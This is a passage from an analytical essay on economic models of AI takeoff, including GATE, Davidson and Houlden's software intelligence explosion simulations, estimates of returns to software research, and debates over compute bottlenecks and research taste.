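In its guide to the online version of GATE, Epoch AI says the model's results depend on the chosen assumptions and are not Epoch's own forecasts. It recommends using the model to study general patterns and calls the quantitative predictions "substantially more uncertain and unreliable".

The program can also fail to find the planner's best plan for some inputs. When a result looks odd, Epoch AI suggests changing the inputs slightly. If the result then changes a lot, the calculation may have failed. The paper advises particular caution with the FLOP gap, the substitution parameter and the planner's aversion to risk. A very small FLOP gap makes automation jump, and a very large one can make it stall, so the fastest and slowest takeoffs are the results most likely to be wrong. GATE calculates in steps of one year, so it can't measure a takeoff that lasts only a few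 months.

Epoch AI published outside reviews of the model. In a favourable one, the economist Ben Golub praised GATE for distinguishing new chip designs, which improve only newly installed chips, from better software, which improves every chip already in use. The distinction is realistic, but the FTM already separated existing chips from new ones.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought GATE was better than earlier models at showing how income from automation pays for more chip factories. But Greenblatt criticised the model for "fatal assumptions" that amount to ignoring AI that is faster or better than people, and was unsure how it would let more capable AI improve research or build factories faster. GATE's 95th-percentile scenario was also much less aggressive than Greenblatt's own median. One simulation never finished.

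The paper's partial answer is that users can raise λ to represent more automated research. At the maximum, λ = 1, the returns are about 3, well above the FTM's 1.25. But research input is still money, so even if AI researchers became a thousand times faster, GATE's software research would not speed up until the economy had grown enough to pay for more of it. Training more capable AI also has no use in GATE once AI can do every human task, so the model cannot simulate the step from AGI to superintelligence.

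Greenblatt's comparison is harder to interpret than the criticism of the equations. GATE's planner invests far more than real companies do, which should make takeoff faster, but leaving out the research loop makes it slower. The high default training requirement could also explain much of the difference from Greenblatt's median, but Greenblatt could not tell which inputs were responsible.

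## Returns to software research in the simulations of 2025

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulate the feedback loop that GATE leaves out. Their model starts once AI can do all AI research and keeps computation fixed from then on, so all further progress comes from better software. They estimate about a 60% chance that the loop produces at least three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance that it produces at least ten. A year of progress here means the average yearly progress in the early 2020s, from software and computation combined.

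These results depend on three inputs: the initial speed-up when AI takes over research, the returns to software research (r), and the distance to the limits of software efficiency. In the 2023 test of the FTM, r ranked only fourth, but it matters more here because, with full automation and fixed computation, it determines whether progress speeds up or slows down.

### The loop at full automation

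The simulations start when an AI company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which increases research labour 900-fold. Davidson and Houlden also assume that nobody pauses the work to check new systems for safety or legal risk.

The model has three equations:

R = L^α · C^(1−α)

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

L = d · A

A is the level of AI software, L is research labour, C is the computation available for experiments, and R is the research input that labour and computation produce together. The exponent α is the weight of labour relative to computation, and d is a constant. As before, λ is the parallelisation penalty and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The third equation feeds software progress back into research, because better software means more AI labour.

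Software includes algorithms, data and everything else that improves AI without more computation. It has doubled when improvements help research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. The authors think software recently doubled every three months by this measure. Training efficiency doubled every eight or nine months. They shortened this to six months to include improvements made after the main training run, and then to three because more efficient training also produces more capable AI.

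### Why one is the threshold

By the definition of r, cumulative research input must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for software to double once, so each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But AI labour has also doubled in the meantime and gets through the work twice as fast. Each doubling then takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. At r = 1, the extra work and the extra labour cancel, and software keeps doubling at a steady pace. Above one, each doubling is quicker than the last, and below one, each is slower.

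This calculation assumes that twice the labour does twice the work. In Davidson and Houlden's model it does less, because of the parallelisation penalty and the fixed computation for experiments. Their formula for the change in doubling time is

2^(p · (1/r − 1)), where p = λα and r = λα/β

With their median of p = 0.3, doubling the labour speeds up research by only 23%. The threshold is still r = 1, since p multiplies the whole exponent, but software speeds up or slows down much more gradually:

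| Returns (r) | Length of ten doublings, p = 1 | Length of ten doublings, p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| 1.2 | 6.3 | 8.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 53 | 15 |

(Lengths are in multiples of the first doubling's length, with r constant.)

This r is also smaller than the ratio λ/β that most other work uses, because it multiplies that ratio by the weight of labour, α. The model's median values are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, which give r = 1.2, while λ/β would be 2.4. An estimate of λ/β from a period when computation was growing is therefore not directly comparable with this model's r.

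The model limits how far software can improve, so that it doesn't reach infinity when r is above one. Each doubling of software lowers r by the same amount, until r reaches zero at the limit. Starting from 1.2, r falls to one after a sixth of the doublings. At the median inputs, acceleration therefore ends after less than two years' worth of progress, and progress slows from then on.

### Sampled ranges and results

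The Monte Carlo analysis draws four inputs independently:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits, in years of progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The distance to the limits has a uniform distribution, and the other three parameters have log-uniform distributions. This gives r a 58% chance of starting above one.

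AI makes at least three years of progress within one year in 57% of runs, and within four months in 41%. It makes at least ten years of progress within one year in 18% of runs, and within four months in 12%. The paper recommends taking at most one significant figure seriously. In reality, computing power would probably keep growing, which would add at least half a year of progress to each year.

These results measure progress over a fixed period, not how long takeoff lasts, but Davidson and Houlden give a rough way to convert them into durations. They estimate that a superintelligent AI researcher is about six years' worth of progress above the starting point. Such an AI's lead over the best human researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one. With every input at its median, their formula gives 7 months for the first three years of progress and 19 months for the next three.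 Takeoff from fully automated AI research to a superintelligent AI researcher would then last about 2.2 years. The forecast *AI 2027* had a median of eight months for a similar interval, and Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 20% chance that progress would be faster than in that scenario.

(The conversion counts a year of overall progress as eight software doublings, because software doubled every three months and supplied half of all progress. The paper converts the distance to the limits at four doublings a year. But the farthest limit would then allow only eight years of progress, and the published 18% chance of ten years would be impossible. The calculations here use eight throughout.)

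### Which input matters most

Davidson and Houlden plot simulations with different values of the three main inputs but do not rank them. Their formula allows a one-at-a-time test. With every input at its median, the fastest year brings 4.4 years of progress. Moving one input at a time gives:

| Input | Progress at the low value | Progress at the high value |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to software research | 1.0 years | 11 years |
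| Initial speed-up | 1.3 years | 6.7 years |
| Distance to the limits | 3.4 years | 5.2 years |
| Returns to parallel labour | 4.3 years | 4.5 years |

Returns to software research have the largest effect, and when they are set to their high value, software reaches its limit in about eight months. The initial speed-up has less effect than one would expect from its wide range. Software that improves faster also gets closer to its limit sooner, so a 16-fold increase in the speed-up gives only about five times as much progress.

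The distance to the limits has little effect here because r is at its median, where progress slows long before software reaches the limit. But with r at 3.6, moving the limit from 6 to 16 years of progress away raises progress in the fastest year from 6 years' worth to 16. Ten years of progress in one year therefore requires both high returns and a distant limit, so it happens in less than a fifth of runs.

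Tests with the online version of the model support this. Removing the limit raises the chance of ten years of progress in one year to about 60%, and so does fixing the initial r at 3.6 while keeping the limit. If r stays at its starting value until software reaches the limit, instead of falling steadily, the chance is about a third. This last test changes only the assumed path of r, not the range of any input, and the paper describes that path as one that "could easily be very wrong in either direction".

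Two variants of the model change other assumptions. One includes the time needed to retrain AI from scratch, which can become a bottleneck as progress speeds up. This has almost no effect on the results, since some of the software improvements go into making training faster. The other starts before full automation and phases in the initial speed-up over five years. This raises the chance of ten years of progress from 17% to 32%, but the chance of three years only from 56% to 59%. Most of the increase must come from two changes to the inputs. Because the simulation starts earlier, this variant raises the median r from 1.2 to 1.7 and moves the limit three years further away. Davidson later confirmed that with unchanged inputs, the gradual variant gives a slower takeoff.

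### How researchers estimate the returns

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. The best data come from computer chess. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which summarises a 2024 study by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, reports an estimate for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Stockfish's developers measure how much each update improves its play, and the researchers converted these gains into the extra computation that would have had the same effect. They measured research input by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the error is roughly normal, there is about a 13% chance that the true value is above one.

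*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this work the most detailed study of the returns to software research so far. But outside chess, the study had only an average growth rate for software in each field, and it measured research effort by counting the people who published papers. Its median estimates were above one for computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming, and programs that solve logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems. None of these four results was statistically significant. Estimates for the whole American economy are much lower, at about 0.25 to 0.32.

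Epoch AI concluded that the data were consistent with a software intelligence explosion but not strong evidence for one. Hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, possibly because better hardware lets researchers try more complex algorithms. In that case, software might improve more slowly if hardware stopped improving.

More recent estimates for AI are somewhat higher:

| Source | Data | Central estimate of r | Range |
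|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mostly the cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives the only estimate of returns to software research whose whole range lies above one. Ho and Whitfill nevertheless consider the evidence weak and propose experiments to replace it, such as randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers.

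Davidson and Houlden's estimate depends more on adjustments than on data. It starts from the computer-vision result and changes it five times:

| Step | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Computer-vision data | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| AI also improves after its main training run | 4 |
| Computation for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer try algorithms on ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
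| Software gets closer to its limits by 2030 | 1.2 |

The first adjustment, a multiplier for greater capability, could alone decide whether r is above one. Small machine-learning experiments suggest a multiplier of 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. The paper uses 2. With the other steps unchanged, 1.7 gives a final r of about 1.0, and 2.5 gives about 1.5. Davidson later noticed that the model's inputs imply a fourfold increase in research speed for each tenfold increase in effective training compute. A separate calculation from survey data gave only about a 2.2-fold increase, although Davidson thought this might be too low.

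The cut from 4 to 3 looks small for a model in which labour and computation have equal weight. If computation for useful experiments had grown as fast as research labour, removing its growth would halve r, and the final median estimate would be about 0.8, below the threshold of 1. A cut of a quarter implies that this computation grew only a third as fast as labour. The paper's argument for a small cut is that the most valuable experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, so companies could not run many more of them even as their computation grew. Whether the median estimate is above the threshold therefore depends on this argument. Ho and Whitfill find that computation bottlenecks could cut the returns by about a factor of three, to below 1.

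As a check, the paper also estimates r by counting only how efficiently AI runs, without converting capability into extra copies. This gives a range of 1 to 2. The method avoids the most speculative step but still uses the same computer-vision data.

### Newer data on running costs

The size of an automated workforce depends on the cost of running AI, not the cost of training it. Tadepalli therefore relies mainly on how quickly AI has come to need less computation to reach a fixed score on a science test. Excluding the effect of better hardware, this efficiency grew about 3.2-fold a year, while staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two growth rates gives r = 1.36.

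The estimate of r depends heavily on how efficiency is measured. Data on training language models give about 1.15, and data on computer vision give about 1.07. A fourth measure, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, gives about 0.1. Tadepalli combines all four into a central estimate of 1.07, so r would fall to one if efficiency grew only 6% more slowly. The growth rates also come from different periods, with figures for running costs beginning in April 2024 and those for staff in late 2022.

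In this model, an explosion also requires AI to take over new research tasks fast enough, so r > 1 is not enough. The efficiency condition holds in 56% of the random draws and the automation condition in 85%, but both hold in only 49%. Explosions occur in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, since the inputs span the published evidence, which is weak.

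### The same returns, different speeds

How fast progress would accelerate depends on more than r. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) averages Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields and gets λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, or r of about 1.4. With these values, each doubling of software takes 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months.

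With the same r but Davidson and Houlden's median of p = 0.3, each doubling would take 94% as long as the last. A tenfold increase in speed would then need about 40 doublings instead of 8.5 and take about six years. The difference comes from λ. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, whereas most models allow at most a twofold increase. The 17-month figure therefore looks too short as a central estimate of the acceleration, even if r is right. However, it includes no initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research.

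Chan and colleagues list reasons why estimates of r could be wrong. Past estimates could be too high because some algorithms improved results only when companies used them with far more computation. They could be too low because most leave out improvements made after the main training run. Counting paper authors could bias them either way, depending on how fast neighbouring fields grew. The equations may also fail for a sudden, enormous increase in research labour, since economists have mostly tested them on growth of a few per cent a year.

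### The initial speed-up

Nobody has observed fully automated AI research, so Davidson and Houlden compare several indirect estimates of how much it would speed up software progress. In one survey, five AI researchers guessed that overall progress would become 2 to 20 times faster, with a geometric mean of 5. If software accounts for half of all progress, that mean implies software would improve about ten times faster. When the same researchers estimated each source of the speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers implied a factor of 28.

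In another survey, researchers expected a tenfold cut in computation to slow their work by 40%. With some further assumptions, this implies a 21-fold speed-up from full automation. The model's own equation gives a 15-fold speed-up. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8, and having each one think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Faster thinking helps more because it avoids the parallelisation penalty.

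The authors' median of 8 is lower than all of these estimates. They argue that weaker AI will already have made many of the easiest improvements before full automation, so the remaining jump should be smaller. This is a sensible reason for caution, but the size of the reduction is a guess. If the true speed-up were 16, everything in the simulation would happen twice as fast.

### The distance to the limits

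Davidson and Houlden estimate the distance to the limits by comparing AI training with human learning. A person's brain may perform the equivalent of about 10^24 FLOP in 30 years of life. If training the first AI that can automate all research takes 10^28 FLOP, AI could become four OOMs more efficient before it learned as efficiently as a person. Because both numbers are uncertain, they use a range of 2 to 6 OOMs.

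They then estimate how much better than the brain a learning system could be:

| Possible improvement | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a system of the brain's size | 10 to 100,000× |
| Spending all learning time on relevant material | 3 to 10× |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300× |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100× |
| Combining the best of human genetic variation | 3 to 10× |
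| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30× |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10× |

Multiplied together, these gains come to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude (OOMs). The paper lowers the upper figure to 10 in case some gains were counted twice. Adding the distance to human learning gives 6 to 16 OOMs. Effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so at that rate this is 6 to 16 years of progress.

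Gains this large would have no precedent in AI. The largest well-documented improvement cut the computation needed to match the language model GPT-2 by about two orders of magnitude in three years. But that improvement was in reproducing an old ability with less computation, whereas the model limits how capable AI can become with a fixed amount of training. There may be more room for the second kind of improvement.

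### Guesswork in formal dress

A critic of the paper asked why it estimates the gain from a better learning algorithm at 3 to 30 times, and not 300 times or 3 million. Known physical limits hardly constrain the answer, and the critic found nothing in the paper that ruled out the larger numbers. The estimate for teaching material has the same problem. Much of the estimate for the initial speed-up comes from five people's guesses, and the authors say they know of no good evidence for the parallelisation penalty. The paper's forty pages of equations and its Monte Carlo analysis could make readers think the forecast rests on much more evidence than it does.

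Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code. He said the paper is long because it approaches each input in several ways, and that the equations let readers see what their own guesses would imply. The paper already contained repeated warnings that the numbers were rough. For the limits, Davidson had asked people with relevant expertise how AI could surpass the brain and by how much, and had others review the answers. He conceded that this produced especially speculative numbers and that the range was probably too narrow. In response to the criticism, he added more warnings and removed the word "exactly" from the paper's description of its aim.

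The reply is convincing about the equations, which are simple enough for anyone to check, but it does not improve the ranges, which affect some results more than others. Davidson reran the model with an upper figure of 16 OOMs beyond human learning instead of 10. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, but the chance of ten years rose by about 10 percentage points. The chance of more than 15 years within four months went from almost nothing to about 10%. The critic's objection is therefore strongest against the low probabilities for the most extreme explosions.

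Even with a wider range for the limits, extreme explosions could remain unlikely, because r could fall below one long before software reached those limits. Davidson pointed out that ten years of progress means about ten orders of magnitude of efficiency gains, far more than AI software has ever achieved. Returns measured over the past decade are weak evidence about whether returns would stay as high after gains of that size.

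## Substitution between research labour and computation

Once an AI company has automated its research, it can add researchers by running more copies of its AI. But with a fixed number of chips, it cannot add computation for experiments, which researchers usually need to find out whether an idea works. Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion therefore expect extra AI labour to help only until the company is getting as much as it can out of its experiments. Progress should then slow, because ideas get harder to find and each one takes more experiments than the last.

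Davidson and Houlden's simulation has no such limit because it uses the Cobb-Douglas form (ρ = 0). If ρ were even slightly below zero, there would be a limit.

### How the ceiling works

With equal weights and computation fixed at its starting level, research input is

Y = [0.5 + 0.5 · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where L is labour relative to its starting level. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, which leaves 0.5^(1/ρ). Unlimited labour therefore multiplies research input by at most 2 at ρ = −1, 4 at ρ = −0.5 and 32 at ρ = −0.2.

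An explosion can end long before research input reaches this ceiling. For progress to accelerate, the effect of extra labour must outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. At the start, 1% more labour gives 0.5% more research input, but this figure falls as labour becomes abundant. With Davidson and Houlden's median values (λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25), acceleration requires it to stay above β/λ, or 0.42%. Solving for L shows that acceleration continues until labour has grown by a factor of

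(λ/β − 1)^(1/|ρ|) = 1.4^(1/|ρ|)

| ρ | Ceiling on research input | Research input with 1,000 times the labour | Growth in labour before acceleration ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2× | 2× | 1.4× |
| −0.5 | 4× | 3.8× | 2× |
| −0.2 | 32× | 10× | 5.4× |
| −0.1 | 1,024× | 18× | 29× |
| 0 | None | 32× | No end |

(λ and β are constant, and better software does not make experiments cheaper.)

Acceleration ends after fewer than three doublings of software at ρ = −0.2, but at ρ = −0.02 it would continue until labour had grown 20-million-fold. Higher returns to software research (r) also prolong acceleration. At the top of Davidson and Houlden's range for r, acceleration at ρ = −0.2 would last until labour had grown about 9,000-fold.

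The ceiling also depends on the weights given to labour and computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training AI models. If labour's weight is one third and computation's is two thirds, the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to 7.6.

### Davidson's case for a high ceiling

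Epoch AI based its version of the objection on a study of American manufacturing, which found an elasticity of substitution between labour and capital of 0.7. This corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about six. Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that he thinks ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0, although he had heard that economic estimates run from −1.2 to −0.15.

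One of Davidson's arguments is that most of these estimates imply ceilings that are too low to believe. A ceiling of six means that even trillions of superintelligent researchers could make AI software improve only six times as fast as it does today. He finds any ceiling below 10 implausible and doubts ceilings below 30. With abundant labour, a company could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of its software. It could also run experiments at a smaller scale, which has no equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

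If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can also run twice as many experiments on AI of a given capability. AI labour and experiments then both double, so research input doubles whatever the value of ρ, and progress accelerates whenever λ is larger than β. This argument is stronger than the one about the ceiling because it implies that there is no shortage of experiments.

Companies could also switch to research that needs little computation, such as building better tools around existing models. The economist Charles Jones has similarly suggested that, across the whole economy, a sudden increase in workers is of limited use at first, but firms invent production methods over time that use them better. This could explain why long-run estimates of ρ are closer to zero. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI might make this adjustment in days or weeks.

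The economic estimates are also weak evidence about AI research. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones.

A critic of the objection pointed out that the ratio of computation to research labour in AI has already changed enormously. The critic estimated that since 2012, computation for experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude and research labour by three or four. If labour and computation have equal influence now, ρ is −0.4, and labour grew by three orders of magnitude, then doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would have sped up progress by only 0.6%. That is hard to believe, and Davidson said the argument made him more confident that ρ is above −0.2, at least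 if computation itself is the scarce input.

Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. He also says the difference between a ρ of −0.2 and 0 matters little until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. That threshold seems too high. With 1,000 times the labour, research input is three times higher at ρ = 0 than at ρ = −0.2, and at Davidson and Houlden's median values, progress at ρ = −0.2 has stopped accelerating long before that point.

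### Whether small experiments are enough

The sceptic can reply that only large experiments are useful. If a useful experiment takes, for example, 1% as much computation as the largest training run, the number of experiments a company can run depends on how it divides its chips between research and training. Better algorithms don't raise this number, because the company also uses them to make its largest models more capable. AI labour would then multiply while the number of useful experiments stayed fixed. The argument from history also fails, because the number of such experiments has not grown by orders of magnitude.

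Some evidence suggests that scale matters. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which algorithms for the main stage of training improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale but 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models. Over five years, those rates compound to gains of 8-fold and 98-fold. Researchers who ran only small experiments would have had trouble seeing most of the improvement.

Davidson answers that researchers might learn to extrapolate from smaller and smaller experiments. He also argues that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years. If these experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed. But the number of researchers grew over the same period, which could have made up for fewer experiments. A single company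 could also have kept its own number of experiments steady by spending more.

A company might get around the limit for a while by keeping its most capable model the same size and using each gain in efficiency to run more experiments at that size. How long this would work depends on whether the lessons from those experiments carry over to larger models, which remains uncertain.

Experiments also take time, and some can't start until others have finished. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected this to constrain progress even with abundant AI labour. Davidson and Houlden used their guesses to estimate the initial speed-up. If software accounts for half of all progress, the guesses imply that it would improve 4 to 40 times faster. If these figures were upper limits on the speed-up from adding labour, ρ would be between −0.5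 and −0.19, almost entirely below Davidson's preferred range. But they are not quite upper limits, since even abundant labour is finite, and they also include delays unrelated to ρ.

Davidson gives good reasons not to apply the manufacturing estimate to AI, but they do not establish how well small experiments predict what works at large scale. The case for an explosion depends heavily on this.

### What four AI companies bought

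The first estimate from AI companies themselves comes from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, which uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company keeps its costs as low as possible, the mix of inputs it buys shows how easily one can replace the other. Their basic equation is

ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/p)

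where K is computation for research, H is staff, w is the average wage and p is the price of computation. The coefficient σ is the elasticity of substitution. When computation becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, the company uses σ% more of it per employee. A σ above one means that unlimited labour faces no ceiling, and a σ below one means that it does.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which makes labour and computation strong substitutes. They then assumed that research depends on the number of near-frontier experiments instead of the amount of computation, and added the size of training runs to the equation. The estimate fell to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). An elasticity of substitution cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra labour adds nothing to research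 without more experiments.

The two estimates interpret the same spending differently. The first uses the price of computation, which fell sharply while wages did not. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computation as it became cheaper, which suggests that it can replace research labour. The second uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose because training runs grew faster than computation became cheaper. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments even as the price rose, which suggests that they could not do without them.

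If σ is above one, software progress can accelerate without limit whenever λ is larger than β. If σ is below one and experiments don't come to need less computation, this can happen only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider it implausible that ideas get easier to find, since human researchers could then have caused unlimited acceleration on their own.

The data are weakest for research computation. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report, which put OpenAI's spending on research computation in 2024 at a third of its spending on training. They applied this ratio to every company and year. The number of near-frontier experiments is therefore constant in their data, and the second estimate can reflect only how headcount changed with prices and the size of training runs. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues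 cite a very different split of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024, with about 90% going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Part of the difference may come from how experiments are defined. Using the wrong ratio does not bias the estimates if the true ratio was constant, but nobody has shown that it was.

The first estimate is also less stable than it looks:

| Data or method | σ, computation | σ, near-frontier experiments |
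|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Adjusted price of computation | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The adjusted price reflects the fact that better algorithms get more research out of the same computation. The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar, but the elasticity of 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold of one. With equal weights, it implies a ceiling of about 300. One standard error lower, at 0.79, the ceiling is 14, and one standard error higher, there is practically no ceiling. However, the adjustment assumes that better algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs. If so, the number of experiments can grow on a fixed stock of chips, and an elasticity below one would no longer be enough to stop an explosion.

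The method also requires that companies can freely buy the cheapest mix of inputs. AI companies have been growing so fast that they may not have been able to train new staff quickly enough, and some got their computation through partnerships instead of at market prices. Either could change the estimates for reasons unrelated to how research works.

### Newer evidence and proposed tests

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They propose that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computation and compare the teams' progress. This would be expensive, so they suggest that using AI labour instead of human labour would be cheaper. Asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both would be cheaper still.

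The survey would probably not settle the question. With equal weights, doubling labour raises research input by 33% at ρ = −1 and by 41% at ρ = 0, and few managers could guess accurately enough to distinguish the two. Increasing labour 100-fold multiplies research input by 2 at ρ = −1, 3.3 at −0.5, 6 at −0.2 and 10 at 0. Experiments with AI labour are more promising because a company can increase it a hundredfold, at least for a small team.

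Companies are already making changes this large outside any experiment. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Data on how this affected research progress would be far more informative than the price changes Whitfill and Wu had to rely on. But the AI improved over the same months, so it would be hard to separate the effects of more AI labour and better AI labour.

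Reports from Anthropic also offer a rough check. Its staff said that an early version of Claude Mythos made them about four times as productive, but the company put the overall speed-up of its research and development at "well short of" twofold. If labour really had increased fourfold, the equal-weight equation would give a speed-up of 2 at ρ = 0 and 1.6 at ρ = −1. The reports could therefore reflect a bottleneck, but people may also overestimate how much AI helps them. In a July note, METR (2026) guesses that the overall speed-up will reach twofold when researchers are about 3.5 times as productive. A twofold speed-up is slightly more than the 1.9-fold speed-up the equation gives at ρ = 0, so the guess implies no severe bottleneck over this range.

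Cunningham and colleagues also suggest avoiding the need to estimate ρ by measuring how much research productivity rises with each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. They calculate that a self-sustaining acceleration requires a rise of at least 15% per point. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, though the percentage has been increasing. It would fall if computation for experiments became scarce, but we can't tell from the current estimate when that would happen.

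### What happens to takeoff duration

Several takeoff models fix the relationship between labour and computation in advance. Davidson and Houlden set ρ to 0, as does METR's simplified model. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes experiment computation the only input to research. Extra AI labour has no effect in that model, so automating research cannot cause an explosion.

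Computation in Tadepalli's model only runs AI researchers, and there are no experiments, so the low share Tadepalli found for substitution between research tasks is not evidence that substitution between research labour and computation is unimportant. The bottleneck that ranked sixth in the FTM's sensitivity test likewise came from tasks that AI could not yet do.

Replacing the Cobb-Douglas equation in Davidson and Houlden's model gives an idea of how much ρ affects duration. Suppose full automation makes software progress eight times faster, their median, and labour and computation have equal influence at that point. With the number of chips fixed, the first three years' worth of AI progress then takes:

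| ρ | Time for three years' worth of progress |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months |
| −0.1 | 12 months |
| −0.2 | 2 years |
| −0.5 | 5 years |
| −1 | 7.5 years |

(λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25 throughout; the calculation leaves out the limits to software efficiency.)

Lowering ρ from 0 to −0.2, which spans Davidson's preferred range, makes this period four times as long. At −0.5, progress is slower than it was in the early 2020s, although a real company would probably keep adding chips. If better software instead reduces the computation each experiment needs as quickly as it makes AI labour more productive, the same progress takes about seven weeks at any ρ, excluding the time needed to train new models. Whether experiments come to need less computation therefore matters at least as much as the elasticity.

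The table may be too optimistic for negative values of ρ, because labour and computation might have equal influence today rather than at full automation. In that case, if ρ were −0.1 or lower, the 900-fold jump in labour that Davidson and Houlden assume would make labour so abundant that progress would slow from the first day, though from a higher speed.

The AI Futures Model varies the strength of the computation bottleneck. One of its inputs is how fast research would go with unlimited coding labour, and the 90% range for this ceiling is 2 to 201. A low ceiling is one of several things that could make takeoff, the period from an Automated Coder to superintelligence, last more than 6.5 years. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, better coding matters less as the project runs short of computation for experiments, so the fastest takeoffs depend on AI getting better at choosing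 which experiments to run. Partly because the model leaves out a shift towards research that needs less computation, one of its developers raised the probability of a takeoff of under a year from the model's 26% to 30%.

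## Research taste and the AI Futures Model

When a company lacks the computation to run every experiment it wants, AI can still speed up research by choosing better experiments. Forecasters call this skill research taste, which covers setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In the AI Futures Model, the length of takeoff, from an Automated Coder to superintelligence, depends heavily on how quickly AI's research taste improves.

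### The simulation behind AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* and a takeoff forecast in April 2025. For each step from one level of AI ability to the next, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need without AI's help. They then estimated how much AI at each level would speed up the work and simulated how long the step would take with that speedup.

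The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecast that each doubling of AI's speed-up of research would take about 0.7 times as long as the last. At that rate, any number of doublings, including the first, would fit into about 3.3 times the length of the first. This acceleration came from the forecasters' guess about a single step, from an AI that codes better than people to one that also does research better than people.

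*Pseudocode for the model* describes a more detailed simulation that the group also drafted. The simulation creates 10,000 possible experiments, each with a random benefit and random times for design, programming, running and analysis. A research team with a taste of 5 picks five experiments at random and runs the one with the largest expected benefit for the time it takes. Each finished experiment makes AI more capable, which shortens every part of later experiments except the running time. The published forecast simulated whole steps in ability instead of individual experiments.

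### Coding, taste and self-improvement

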